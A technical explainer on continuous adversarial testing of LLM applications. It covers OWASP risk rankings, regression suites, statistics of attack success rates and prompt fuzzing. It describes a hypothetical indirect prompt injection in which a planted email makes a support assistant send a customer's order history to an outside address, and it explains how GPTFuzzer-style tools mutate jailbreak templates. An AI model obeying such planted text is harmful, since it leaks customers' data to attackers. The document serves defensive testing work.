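# Continuous adversarial testing of language-model applications: fuzzing, purple-team drills and canary secrets

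## What continuous adversarial testing is and how one cycle works

Continuous adversarial testing means repeatedly attacking a software system throughout its working life to find its security failures before outsiders do. Organisations now apply it to products built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. It borrows three older techniques: fuzzing, in which a program generates many hostile inputs; purple-team drills, in which attackers and defenders share information while an attack runs; and canaries, secret strings with no legitimate use, whose appearance reveals a leak. The team turns each confirmed failure into a test that it reruns after every change and a rule that raises an alarm if the failure recurs in live use.

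### The application and an example

Testers attack the whole product, not only the model. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on LLM systems that use tools, describes a typical design. Someone gives the system a goal. The model, or a program around it, picks the next action, and a tool such as a web browser, a database query or a mail server interface carries it out. A retriever may search a store of documents and add relevant passages to the model's input. Memory keeps the conversation and the intermediate results, and the loop repeats until the system reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. Developers add instructions hidden from the user (the system prompt), permissions for each tool, and filters on inputs and outputs.

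An imaginary online shop has a support assistant of this kind, which reads customer email, looks up orders, and can send messages and issue refunds. Its hidden instructions set out the refund policy and require it to write only to the customer who placed the order. During a test, somebody plants an instruction in an email. When a member of staff asks the assistant to deal with the morning's complaints, it reads that email with the rest, looks up an order history and sends that history to an address outside the shop that belongs to no customer. This happens without anyone breaking into a server, because the assistant has permission to read the records in the database and to send messages through the mail system.

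A database can tell a command from a value if the programmer marks which is which, but language models have no equivalent defence. The software vendor Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the retrieved documents and the tools' results as one stream of tokens (word fragments), and nothing enforces a boundary between them. Dehghantanha concludes that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and must check the model's output before anything executes it.

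### Why one test before launch is not enough

The same input can produce different outputs. A model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and most applications choose among them at random according to those probabilities, so an attack that fails once may work later. Suppose a planted email succeeds on one attempt in twenty. A tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong, while an attacker who sends twenty such emails has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the attempts are independent).

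More testing before launch would deal with that problem, at extra cost, but it would not cover changes after launch. The vendor replaces the model, and the new one gives different weight to the sentence in the hidden instructions that used to block the attack. A colleague rewrites those instructions to make the assistant friendlier. The shop adds a tool that creates shareable links, which gives order data a second way to leak. The data changes even when the shop releases nothing, because strangers write to the assistant every day.

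Some repairs hold up better than others when the application changes. If code outside the model compares each recipient with the address on the customer's account, the check works the same way whichever model the shop rents. But it covers only the messages that pass through it, and the new link tool would bypass it.

### The classes of attack

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. According to Real Python, the weakness comes from joining untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted author. In direct injection, the person at the interface types the instruction. In indirect injection, a third party plants it in content that the system will read, such as a web page, a document or a tool's result. The shop's email is an indirect injection, and the member of staff who triggered it did nothing wrong. The attacker only needs to be able to send an email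 that the assistant will open.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose lists of common software risks guide many security teams, defines prompt injection more broadly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, its definition covers any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even input from a legitimate user. The narrower definition suits testing better because it involves an attacker with a goal, and a tester can check whether the attacker reached it.

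Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, by the testing-software vendor Promptfoo, credits the security researcher Simon Willison with distinguishing injection, which targets the way an application handles outside data, from jailbreaking, which targets the model itself. The two overlap, because a planted email can also carry a jailbreak, and OWASP's 2025 edition classified jailbreaking under injection. The distinction still helps in choosing repairs, because a shop that rents its model cannot retrain it against jailbreaks but can limit what a planted email can trigger. A model that refuses every dangerous request might still have complied with the request in this example, because sending somebody an order history is the assistant's normal work.

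Hidden instructions leak when an attacker extracts or reconstructs text that the developer meant only for the model. SecureFlag, a security-training vendor, includes the system prompt, retrieved policy text and tool descriptions in this category. The attacker may not need the exact words. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* notes that people can work out many of an application's restrictions just by using it and watching the results. The harm depends on what the developer put in the hidden text. Leaking the refund policy would embarrass the shop, while leaking a database password would give the attacker access to the database.

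A language-model application may expose one user's data to another by repeating personal data that the first user entered. Dehghantanha notes that if the document search ignores access rights, it can also return documents that the person asking has no right to see. In systems that several client companies share, attackers may be able to infer facts about other clients' documents even where authentication works, according to *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article SC Media produced in partnership with OWASP.

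Unauthorised tool use occurs when an attacker gets the application to take an action that the attacker could not take alone, such as issuing a fraudulent refund. OWASP has a related category, "excessive agency", which it traces to applications with more functions, permissions or autonomy than their job requires. Faulty tool code makes the problem worse. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution across 11 frameworks for building such systems.

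Real attacks combine these classes. The attack in the shop's finding starts with indirect injection, then uses the mail tool without authorisation, and ends by leaking customer data. Recording it only as "prompt injection" would leave out the last two steps, where the shop could most easily have stopped it.

### Where OWASP ranks them

OWASP (2026) dates the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications to 3 August 2026 on its own site. However, Eric (2026), in the Chinese-language blog post *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found that the main list page still showed the 2025 edition on 12 August. SC Media gives the new order in full, and the table compares it with the classes above.

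| Attack class | In the support assistant | OWASP 2026 category and rank |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A user types an instruction that overrides the shop's | Prompt injection, 1 |
| Indirect prompt injection | A stranger plants the instruction in an email | Prompt injection, 1 |
| Jailbreaking | A user gets the model to write content it should refuse | No category of its own |
| Leakage of hidden instructions | The assistant reveals its refund rules | Hidden context exposure, 8 |
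| Leakage between users | One customer receives another's order details | Sensitive information disclosure, 2; through shared document search, also vector and embedding weaknesses, 9 |
| Unauthorised tool use | The assistant issues a refund that nobody approved | Excessive agency, 3 |

The other categories are supply chain risks (4), data and model poisoning (5), unbounded consumption (6), misinformation (7) and improper output handling (10). Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the ten categories are the same as in 2025, but eight have changed position and "system prompt leakage" now has the broader name "hidden context exposure".

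Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 ranked risks by a vote among practitioners. For 2026, the vote carried 75% of the weight and a set of 6,639 recorded incidents the other 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if injection were less common than practitioners fear, or if the databases filed successful injections under the leaks that followed. Prompt injection's first place therefore reflects professional judgement rather than measured frequency. Excessive agency has stronger support for its rise from sixth place to third, since both the vote and the incident data favoured it.

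The project leads, quoted by Help Net Security, advise building the system so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks." Testers should therefore check what the application does after the model obeys a planted instruction, because that determines how serious the weakness is. The leads also say that their list treats the model as a component, and that OWASP's separate list for agentic applications, released in December 2025, covers models that can call tools and carry memory from one session to the next. The support assistant can send mail and pay out money, so its testers need both lists.

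### One cycle, step by step

The cycle begins when a tester at the shop, or a fuzzing program, writes attack emails that try to extract order data, varying their wording, language, layout and the position of the instruction. The emails go into a copy of the application with invented customers and a mail server that captures outgoing messages without delivering them.

One of the emails appears to work, and the team has to confirm it using an oracle, the testers' word for whatever determines that a run has failed. The best oracle here is a short program that checks the captured mail for order data sent to an address that belongs to no customer. The assistant's reply is unreliable evidence because it may say that the assistant declined the request when the message has already gone, or that it sent a message that never left. The team restores the same starting state, runs the email many times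 and records how often the data gets out, along with the versions of the model, the instructions and the tools. A confirmed and reproducible failure is a finding. When the system includes a model, "reproducible" means that the failure recurs at a measurable rate, which may be far below 100%.

The shop then has three ways to repair the flaw. It could add a firmer sentence to the hidden instructions, which is easy, but they already included a rule to write only to the customer. This finding illustrates why OWASP, as SC Media reports, advises never relying on hidden context alone to enforce authorisation. The shop could instead filter incoming mail for suspicious text, or have program code check every recipient against the customer's account before a message leaves. The recipient check removes this route whatever the model does, but a customer who wants her invoice sent to her accountant will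 now need a human to approve it.

The team then stores the email, the starting state and the oracle in its regression suite, the collection of past findings that it reruns after every change. The suite should also include legitimate tasks, such as sending a customer her own order history, because otherwise an assistant that refused to send anything would get a perfect score. Many teams also use a release gate, a rule that blocks a new version when the suite's results cross a set limit.

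A detection rule applies the finding to the live system. The shop's rule might raise an alert whenever the assistant tries to send order data to an address that isn't in the customer's record. Because the rule checks the assistant's action, not the wording of the email, it can also catch malicious emails that no tester thought of. The alert is useful even if the repair holds, because it shows that someone is attempting the attack.

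Finally, the team attacks the repaired application. It resends the original email, then sends new ones aimed at whatever the repair left open, such as the refund tool or the notes that staff attach to an order. If any of these attacks succeeds, the team starts another round.

### Where the three practices came from

Fuzzing dates from the late 1980s, when Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to Unix utilities. In 1990 Miller, Fredriksen and So reported that they could crash or hang between a quarter and a third of the programs they tried. Later tools kept the inputs that reached new parts of a program's code and varied those further. Purple teaming grew out of red-team exercises, which computer security adopted from the military. In these exercises a red team attacks and a blue team defends, and the attackers traditionally kept their methods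 secret until a final report. In a purple-team drill, named for the mixture of the two colours, the defenders learn what the attackers are doing while there is still time to adjust their alarms. Canaries are named after the birds that miners carried to warn of gas. Network defenders have long planted false documents and unused passwords to warn of intruders, as Clifford Stoll did in the 1980s when he used invented defence files to keep an intruder connected at a Berkeley laboratory.

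Natural language breaks assumptions behind each of these. Miller's students knew a program had failed because it crashed, but the support assistant can follow the wrong person's instructions without crashing, so somebody has to define failure and write an oracle for it. Random characters make poor attacks on a language model, which responds to meaning, so a fuzzer has to vary the wording while preserving the meaning. For the same reason, blocking one phrasing of an attack stops very little. A canary string may leak in pieces or in altered form, and a search for the exact string would miss it.

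### What kinds of evidence exist

Evidence about these methods comes from five kinds of work, each suited to a different question. From the number of tests passed, a team can calculate how high an attack's true success rate could still be. This needs no experiment, but it depends on assumptions such as the independence of the runs. Controlled experiments on attackers compare ways of searching for failures against the same target, and can establish whether an attacker who adapts to the responses succeeds where a fixed list of inputs fails. Comparative tests run several detectors on the same material to measure what share of attacks each one catches and how many innocent requests it flags. Training experiments feed findings back into a model or a filter and then attack it again, to test whether the defence has improved in general or only against the attacks used in training. Reports from deployed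 systems are the only evidence of what happens with real users and real attackers, but the organisations concerned decide what to publish. Such a report can therefore establish that a failure occurred or that a method found something, but seldom how often either happens elsewhere.

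## Turning findings into regression tests, and what a passing suite proves

A finding helps with later releases only if the team can rerun it and get comparable results. The shop's planted email worked when it arrived among a morning's complaints, against one model version, with one set of tools and particular orders in the database. A regression test has to specify all of these conditions, and someone has to decide how many clean runs are enough to call the flaw fixed.

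### From a finding to a stored test

The team first cuts the attack down to the smallest input that still works. It removes the other complaints, then the quoted thread, the signature and the formatting, and reruns the assistant after each cut. Because the attack works only some of the time, a few failures after a cut do not prove that the removed text was necessary. Suppose the original email extracted order data in 8 of 20 runs (40%). A shortened email that works equally well would still fail five times in a row about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), but the chance of it failing twenty times in a row is less than 1 in 25,000. The short version makes it easier to see which part of the application failed. The original is also worth keeping, because a replacement model might ignore the bare instruction but still follow it inside a long, plausible complaint.

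The next step is to record the conditions under which the failure occurred. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that reproducing an agent's failure requires controlling, replaying or at least logging the random elements of the run, and that current testing frameworks give limited support for this. The randomness can't just be switched off. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, a proposed method for specifying and testing business agents, says that model output varies between runs even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to make the model always choose the likeliest token. Song attributes this to arithmetic rounding and the way providers batch requests, and recommends a "run manifest" that links each execution to its inputs, its tool responses and the exact versions in use. For the shop's finding, the stored record might look like this.

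| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack input | The shortened email, with the original alongside |
| Starting state | Two invented customers, three orders, empty conversation memory |
| Configuration | Model version and settings; versions of the hidden instructions, tools, permissions, filters and document store |
| Forbidden outcome | A captured message or a new shareable link carries order data to an address missing from the customer's record |
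| Rate before the repair | 8 of 20 runs |
| Variants | Other wordings, languages and positions in the email; the same goal through the link tool |
| Legitimate partner | A customer asks for her own order history and receives it |
| History | Severity, date, parent finding, repair, owner |

The forbidden outcome is the same action through any tool, so it also covers the link tool, which the original attack did not use. The oracle therefore has to check the tool log as well as the captured mail.

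A simple test harness replays tool answers in the sequence they were recorded. If a new version of the assistant looks up the customer before the order rather than after it, the harness returns the wrong record and the test fails for a reason unrelated to security. Song therefore recommends stand-in tools that choose each answer based on the call's arguments and the current state of the simulated session.

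Pairing an attack test with a legitimate request helps catch fixes that stop the attack by making the assistant useless. Microsoft measured both violations and interference with permitted requests in a test of an assistant that could read records of customers in sensitive tiers, such as VIPs. A defensive prompt cut violations only from 8% to 6%, while a rule in code that inspected the result of each read and blocked the sensitive ones cut them to zero. None of the configurations interfered with permitted requests.

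### Exploration and consolidation

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes two stages for turning attacks into regression tests. During exploration, testers or automated attackers look for inputs that make the application break its safety, privacy or scope rules, and the team sorts through the attacks that worked. During consolidation, the team turns a subset of those attacks into reproducible cases and adds them to its standing suites. It freezes a compact selection, covering the core workflows and earlier failures, as a regression suite. This suite runs automatically whenever the model or its provider changes, when someone edits the prompt templates or the retrieval ranking, and after a major update to the documents. The team compares the results with the previous baseline using the same oracles as before. The outputs need not match word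 for word, since two differently worded refusals are equally good.

Zhou developed the scheme around an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform, and acknowledges that it still lacks an empirical evaluation across organisations, so there is no evidence yet that teams who follow it ship fewer failures. Its division of labour is reasonable, but it sets no metrics or thresholds and doesn't specify which successful attacks should stay in the test suite permanently. For the shop, one case for each distinct route to a forbidden action would be a sensible start. Arithmetic can help decide how many clean runs amount to a pass.

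### Repeated attempts

The chance that at least one of twenty planted emails gets through is a case of a general formula. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each of k independent attempts, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times succeeds with probability 63%.

Testing attacks over multiple attempts may give more realistic results, according to early work by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency. Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning tools, reports that average attack success in that work rose from 57% to 80% with repeated attempts.

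Real attempts are rarely independent, however, and published figures can be used to check the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong injection attacks against one of Anthropic's models after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for two later models after 1 and 15 attempts. VentureBeat reports figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards. The table compares each observed result with the formula's prediction from the single-attempt rate.

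| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Observed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% | Schneier |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% | Schneier |

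Every observed figure falls below the prediction, probably because some scenarios are easier to break than others. If 5% of a benchmark's scenarios gave way on the first attempt and the rest never did, the success rate would be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a hundred, whereas the formula predicts 99%. Whenever p varies between scenarios, putting the average p into the formula overstates the average success rate over k attempts.

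Dependence can also hurt the defender, because an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt. Successes also carry over between targets. In a public competition with 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found attack strategies that transferred across 21 of 41 target behaviours. Someone who breaks one behaviour has therefore learned something about the others, and a clean result on all 41 is weaker evidence than 41 independent results would be. To find out what happens after 100 hostile emails, the shop should send 100 rather than extrapolate from one.

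### What zero failures rule out

After the repair, the team runs the stored email 300 times and sees no leak. The true rate need not be zero, because an attack that works once in a thousand attempts would probably produce the same result. The usual way to express what remains possible is to find the highest rate at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time. That means solving

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

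If 300 runs all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. So 300 clean runs cannot exclude a failure rate of 1%, and at that rate the formula for repeated attempts gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted an injection attack in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment with no extra safeguards. This puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 1.5%. The bound applies only to that environment; in a graphical interface, the success rate against the same model was 17.8%.

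The bound also depends on what the 300 runs consisted of. If they all used one email, the bound applies only to that email. If the team sent ten copies each of 30 different emails, the bound depends on how much the emails differ. In the extreme case, where each email either always works or never does, the ten copies are redundant, so the team has 30 observations and the upper bound is 9.5%. That bound applies to emails like the 30 in the test. It is a poor guide to how often somebody who studies the repair and writes a new email would succeed, which is why fixed tests tend to overstate robustness.

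### Telling two versions apart

An attack success rate belongs to the session that produced it and may not reproduce, warn Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, who recommend repeated executions. How many depends on the size of the difference that the team wants to detect. For two versions with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation for the number of runs per version is

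n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, which means a one-in-twenty chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The formula gives about 765 runs per version to distinguish 1% from 3%, and about 2,300 to distinguish 1% from 2%.

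Large changes take few runs to confirm. If the repair cuts the attack success rate for the shop's email from 40% to 5%, about 20 runs of each version should show it. A small deterioration after a model upgrade takes many more runs to detect, and a team that reruns each stored attack five times will usually miss it.

The same calculation helps in reading developers' charts. Anthropic reports that, with improved safeguards, attacks on browser agents succeeded 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 1.9% against Sonnet 4.5, with about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per configuration. Those samples are large by most teams' standards, but telling 1.4% from 1.9% would take about 10,000 independent attempts per model. Anthropic's attacker also had 100 attempts per environment, so the attempts within an environment were probably related. The ranking of the two safeguarded models is therefore much less certain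 than the difference between Opus 4.5 with and without safeguards, 1.4% against 8.0%, which is far too large for chance to explain easily.

### Correcting for an oracle that makes mistakes

The shop's program for checking recipients should make few mistakes. Other findings need an oracle that judges meaning. For instance, a string match cannot determine whether the assistant revealed the substance of its refund rules, so teams often use a second language model as the judge.

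Such a judge errs in two ways. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean runs that it correctly passes. If θ is the true failure rate, the flagged runs consist of real failures that the judge caught and clean runs that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

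Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. Both estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of outputs with known true labels.

Suppose the judge flags 5% of runs, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected failure rate is 0.02/0.87, or 2.3%. A thousand runs would then include about 23 real failures. The judge would flag about 21 of them, along with about 29 of the 977 clean runs, so more than half of its flags would be false.

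The correction depends on accurate calibration. If the specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.97, the same 5% would correspond to a true rate of 1.2%, and at 0.95 it would correspond to zero. To know the specificity to within one percentage point, the team would need roughly 1,100 labelled clean runs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that calibration errors have a larger effect as the denominator shrinks, as it does when the judge is weak.

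To save labelling effort when comparing two versions, teams calibrate the judge once and use the same figures for both. This is safe only if the judge errs equally often on each. Fiedler's more worrying result is that, on biology questions from a standard benchmark, the judges were much better at grading one model's answers than another's. In the worst case, the shared calibration gave a confident verdict for the wrong model.

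The shop could make the same mistake after an upgrade. Suppose the old version's true failure rate is 2.3%, as above, and the new version's is 3%. The new model words its replies more clearly, so the judge's specificity on them rises to 0.99, and the judge now flags 3.7% of the runs. Correcting that figure with the old calibration gives 0.8%, so the team would conclude that the application had improved when it had got worse. Labelling a fresh sample of the new version's outputs would prevent this, as would an oracle that checks actions, where the forbidden outcome allows one.

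### Release gates

A release gate based only on the overall pass rate will let through some releases it should stop. In Song's invented example, an edit to a moderation agent's prompt raises its pass rate from 91.0% to 93.5%, mostly because the agent stops sending harmless reviews to a human. But the edit also makes the agent approve three reviews that contain personal data, where the old version approved none.

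Song's remedy is zero tolerance for severe actions, such as unauthorised tool calls or leaks of personal data. Each safety case runs three to five times, and a single failure blocks the release, even if the average is high. For ordinary quality, each scenario must meet a minimum, such as 95%, separately. A limit on needless refusals prevents an agent from passing by handing everything to staff.

A zero-tolerance gate can still miss an attack that works 5% of the time, because such an attack has a 77% chance of failing in all five runs. Five clean runs show only that the success rate is below about 45%, at 95% confidence. The gate is good at stopping gross failures, but it needs hundreds of runs for the few findings that could seriously hurt the shop.

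It also needs a reliable oracle. Suppose the shop has 200 severe cases and runs each five times. A judge with a specificity of 0.97 would raise about 30 false alarms in those thousand runs, and no version would ship. Song requires deterministic checks for safety rules, which avoids most of this problem, and counts it as a failure when the grader cannot reach a verdict. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for regression-testing agents, has a separate "inconclusive" verdict for when there are too few runs to support a result. The two approaches are compatible if an inconclusive result on a severe case blocks the release until the team has done more runs.

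For everything below the severe category, comparison with the previous version is usually more informative than a fixed limit. Song recommends running both versions on the same cases and applying McNemar's test, which looks only at the cases where they disagree. If b cases passed before and fail now, and c cases failed before and pass now, the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that out of 500 cases, 20 fail in both versions, 12 fail only in the new one and 3 failed only in the old one. The statistic is 64/15, or 4.3, so the deterioration is probably real. Without the pairing, the team would compare 23 failures with 32, a difference that chance could easily produce.

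Testing each of the 500 cases separately would bring back the false alarms. At a 5% level, up to 25 would look significantly different even if nothing had changed. It is better to apply one test to a whole family of cases, then rerun any suspicious case before blocking a release over it.

### What runs when, and what it costs

Song separates cheap tests from expensive ones. Tests of the code around the model use canned model responses and cost almost nothing, so they can run on every change. Before the change is merged, 5% to 15% of the full test collection also runs. This subset contains every safety scenario, every previously fixed failure, every test related to the rule being changed, and a sample of ordinary tasks. Song advises against using a cheaper model for this step because models differ in how well they follow instructions.

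The full collection, with variants and longer conversations, suits a nightly run, which can also catch changes that the shop did not make. Bhardwaj gives a hypothetical example of a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday but 71% by Wednesday because the provider has silently updated the model. A suite triggered only by the shop's own edits would miss such a change.

A new model requires the most testing. Song treats even a migration forced by the provider as a release, comparing both versions on a protected set of cases. Zhou recommends adding fresh attacks to the full regression run when the provider or the feature's scope changes, and running only a partial suite for minor prompt edits. The advice on minor edits is questionable because, as Song observes, the parts of a long prompt interact, so a sentence added for one case routinely breaks another. Editors cannot always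 tell in advance which edits are minor, so the partial suite should include all the severe cases.

The price per run dominates the budget, and Bhardwaj's figures for it differ enormously. In the introduction, Bhardwaj estimates that one regression check costs $25,000 to $75,000, assuming 50 scenarios, about 100 trials per scenario to detect a ten-point deterioration, and $5 to $15 for each complex run on a leading model. Yet the 7,605 trials in the paper's experiments cost $227 in total, or about three cents each. The table applies both prices to an imagined suite of 400 cases at the shop.

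| Occasion | What runs | Runs | At $0.03 | At $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each change | 60 cases, five times each | 300 | $9 | $1,500 |
| Every night | All 400 cases, five times each | 2,000 | $60 | $10,000 |
| Model upgrade | All 400 cases five times on both versions, plus 765 runs per version for the ten worst findings | 19,300 | $579 | $96,500 |

A short exchange about an order would cost closer to the lower price, so the shop could afford the whole programme. A team whose agent works for an hour per task would have to choose which parts of it to run.

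Sequential testing reduces the number of runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the shop wants to know whether an attack's rate is nearer 1% or 3%. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 3 (0.03/0.01) after each failure, and multiplies it by 0.98 (0.97/0.99) after each clean run. The team concludes that the rate is 3% if the score reaches 16, or 1% if it falls to 0.21. These limits correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the higher rate. For example, the test ends if the first 77 runs are all clean, or if three failures occur within the first 28. Bhardwaj reports that this method cut the number of trials by 78% in all three of the paper's scenarios.

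Bhardwaj also proposes rechecking old recordings, which incurs no model fees because the agent doesn't run again. This works for questions about past behaviour, such as whether last month's runs broke a rule the team wrote this morning. But a recording of the old model cannot show whether the new one will obey the planted email.

### How a suite decays

Duplicates accumulate first, because a successful attack is easy to reword and every rewording looks like a new test. If 40 of the shop's 300 attack cases derive from the same email, a repair to the recipient check makes all 40 pass and raises the overall pass rate by 13 percentage points. Each record includes the parent finding, so the team can group such cases and count each group as one. The variants still help check a repair, so the team should keep a few that differ in language or position and drop those that differ only by a synonym.

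Tests that fail at random need a different response in adversarial testing than in ordinary software. Bhardwaj cites research in which 2% to 16% of test failures in large projects were "flaky", meaning that a test passed or failed without any change to the code. Programmers treat these as faults in the test, and many build systems rerun a failed test and accept a later pass. Doing this with an attack case hides the finding, so the team should count every successful attack. If an attack works 20% of the time and the build system accepts any pass in three tries, the suite reports a failure only when the attack succeeds all three times, which happens 0.8% of the time.

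The test environment itself sometimes fails, for example when a stand-in mail server times out or memory is left over from an earlier case. The harness should record these faults as errors, never as passes, and someone should fix them promptly, because staff soon learn to ignore a suite that always shows errors. Resetting the assistant's memory between cases, as Song recommends, removes one common cause.

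The most damaging form of decay is a repair that fits only the stored wording. A developer sees the failing email, adds its key phrase to a filter, and the test passes. An attacker who phrases the request differently still gets the order history. Some developers do this knowingly, but it can also happen through many small edits that the team kept because each improved the suite's results. Automatic prompt optimisers are especially prone to this, and Song forbids an optimiser to change the criteria the team uses to score it.

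A hidden set of cases makes the problem measurable. Song reserves some cases for release checks and restricts access to them so that nobody can tune the prompt against them. If an engineer has to open a hidden case to debug a failure, that case moves to the ordinary suite and a new one replaces it. The shop could ask a tester who had no part in the repair to write 50 emails aimed at the same forbidden outcome. If 2% of the stored attacks succeed and 12% of the hidden ones do, the repair is probably fitted to the wording of the stored attacks. The hidden set needs regular replacement even if nobody has looked inside, because some information about it leaks into the design each time the team picks the candidate with the best hidden score.

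Song's rule is to keep the test for every fixed failure once the repair is merged. The team may update or retire an obsolete case only after a review, never because it blocks a release. The rule is sound for security findings, because a test that has passed for a year may fail when a new model arrives, but it makes the suite grow. The team could reasonably retire a case if the tool involved no longer exists, if the shop has changed the policy behind the forbidden outcome, or if another case covers the same route at least as well. Cases that have passed for a long time can move from the run on every change to the nightly run, unless they concern a severe action.

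Adding tests also makes success rates harder to compare over time. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) analyses 38 evaluation runs over more than 20 internal releases of one application. During that period, the question bank grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, and the success rate declined as the questions became harder. A manager who saw only the rate might have concluded that the product was getting worse. To check, the team would have to run an old release against the new bank, which is possible only if it has kept the old configuration and the provider still offers the old model.

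## Fuzzing prompts: the search procedure and the experiments on it

A regression suite contains only known attacks. The shop needs new attacks to learn whether a repair stops anything beyond the stored email, but people write them slowly. A fuzzer produces them automatically by altering existing attacks, trying the results on the application and building on the ones that work.

### The loop

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, adapted AFL, a well-known fuzzer for ordinary software, to jailbreak testing. Later prompt fuzzers follow much the same pattern. At the shop it would run like this:

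1. The team fills a seed pool with existing attacks, such as the emails in its regression suite.
2. The fuzzer selects one seed.
3. A mutator turns the seed into a new email.
4. The fuzzer resets the test copy of the assistant, delivers the email and lets the assistant deal with its inbox.
5. The oracle checks the captured mail and the tool log for order data going to an address outside the customer's record.
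6. If data got out, the new email joins the pool and the fuzzer can select it later. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it. Either way, it updates its record of how well that seed's offspring perform.

The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The last step makes this a search. A model asked for a thousand rewordings of one email would produce a thousand versions, each one alteration away from the original, whereas a fuzzer can reach an attack ten alterations away, as long as each version in between worked well enough to stay in the pool. The pool also records each new attack's parent, which the regression suite needs.

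GPTFuzzer splits each attack into a question, which is the harmful request, and a template, which is the text around it. The fuzzer changes only the template, so it can try one template with 100 questions and use the fraction that succeed as the reward. The shop could do the same by trying each new email in ten starting situations with different customers and orders.

### Why a language model does the mutating

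AFL changes the bits and bytes of its inputs. That suits image files or network packets, where one altered byte can send a program down a different path, but it turns an email into nonsense. Yu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT rewrite the templates, using five mutators. They also ran the fuzzer with each mutator alone against Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, and measured how many of 100 questions the best resulting template got the model to answer.

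| Mutator | What it does | Best template, using this mutator alone |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Writes a new template in a similar style with different content | 37% |
| Crossover | Merges two templates into one | 47% |
| Expand | Adds material at the beginning | 39% |
| Shorten | Condenses the template | 23% |
| Rephrase | Keeps the meaning and changes the wording | 32% |
| All five together | | 60% |

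"Expand" adds text only at the beginning because ChatGPT often failed to insert it in the middle when asked. The rewriting model samples its output at random, so applying the same mutator twice to the same seed gives two different results.

A rewriting model can also accidentally delete the malicious instruction from the shop's email. The assistant will then behave correctly, but the run will have tested nothing. Before the email goes to the assistant, a quick check that it still contains the outside address avoids such runs.

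The number of possible variants grows quickly. Choosing one of five mutators at each of three steps gives 125 different sequences from a single seed, and each sequence can produce many texts. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026), which mutates the markup that separates the system's text from the user's, also points out that the possibilities grow exponentially with the number of steps, so a fuzzer needs feedback to guide its search.

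### Choosing the next seed

A fuzzer that always picks its most successful seed may never discover that another would have done better, while one that picks at random spends most of its budget on weak seeds. The upper-confidence-bound score, which GPTFuzzer offers as one of its selection methods, balances the two:

score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1)).

Here r̄ is the seed's mean reward, n is the number of times the fuzzer has selected it, and N is the total number of selections so far. The second term is large for seeds that the fuzzer has selected only a few times, and the constant c sets the weight of that term.

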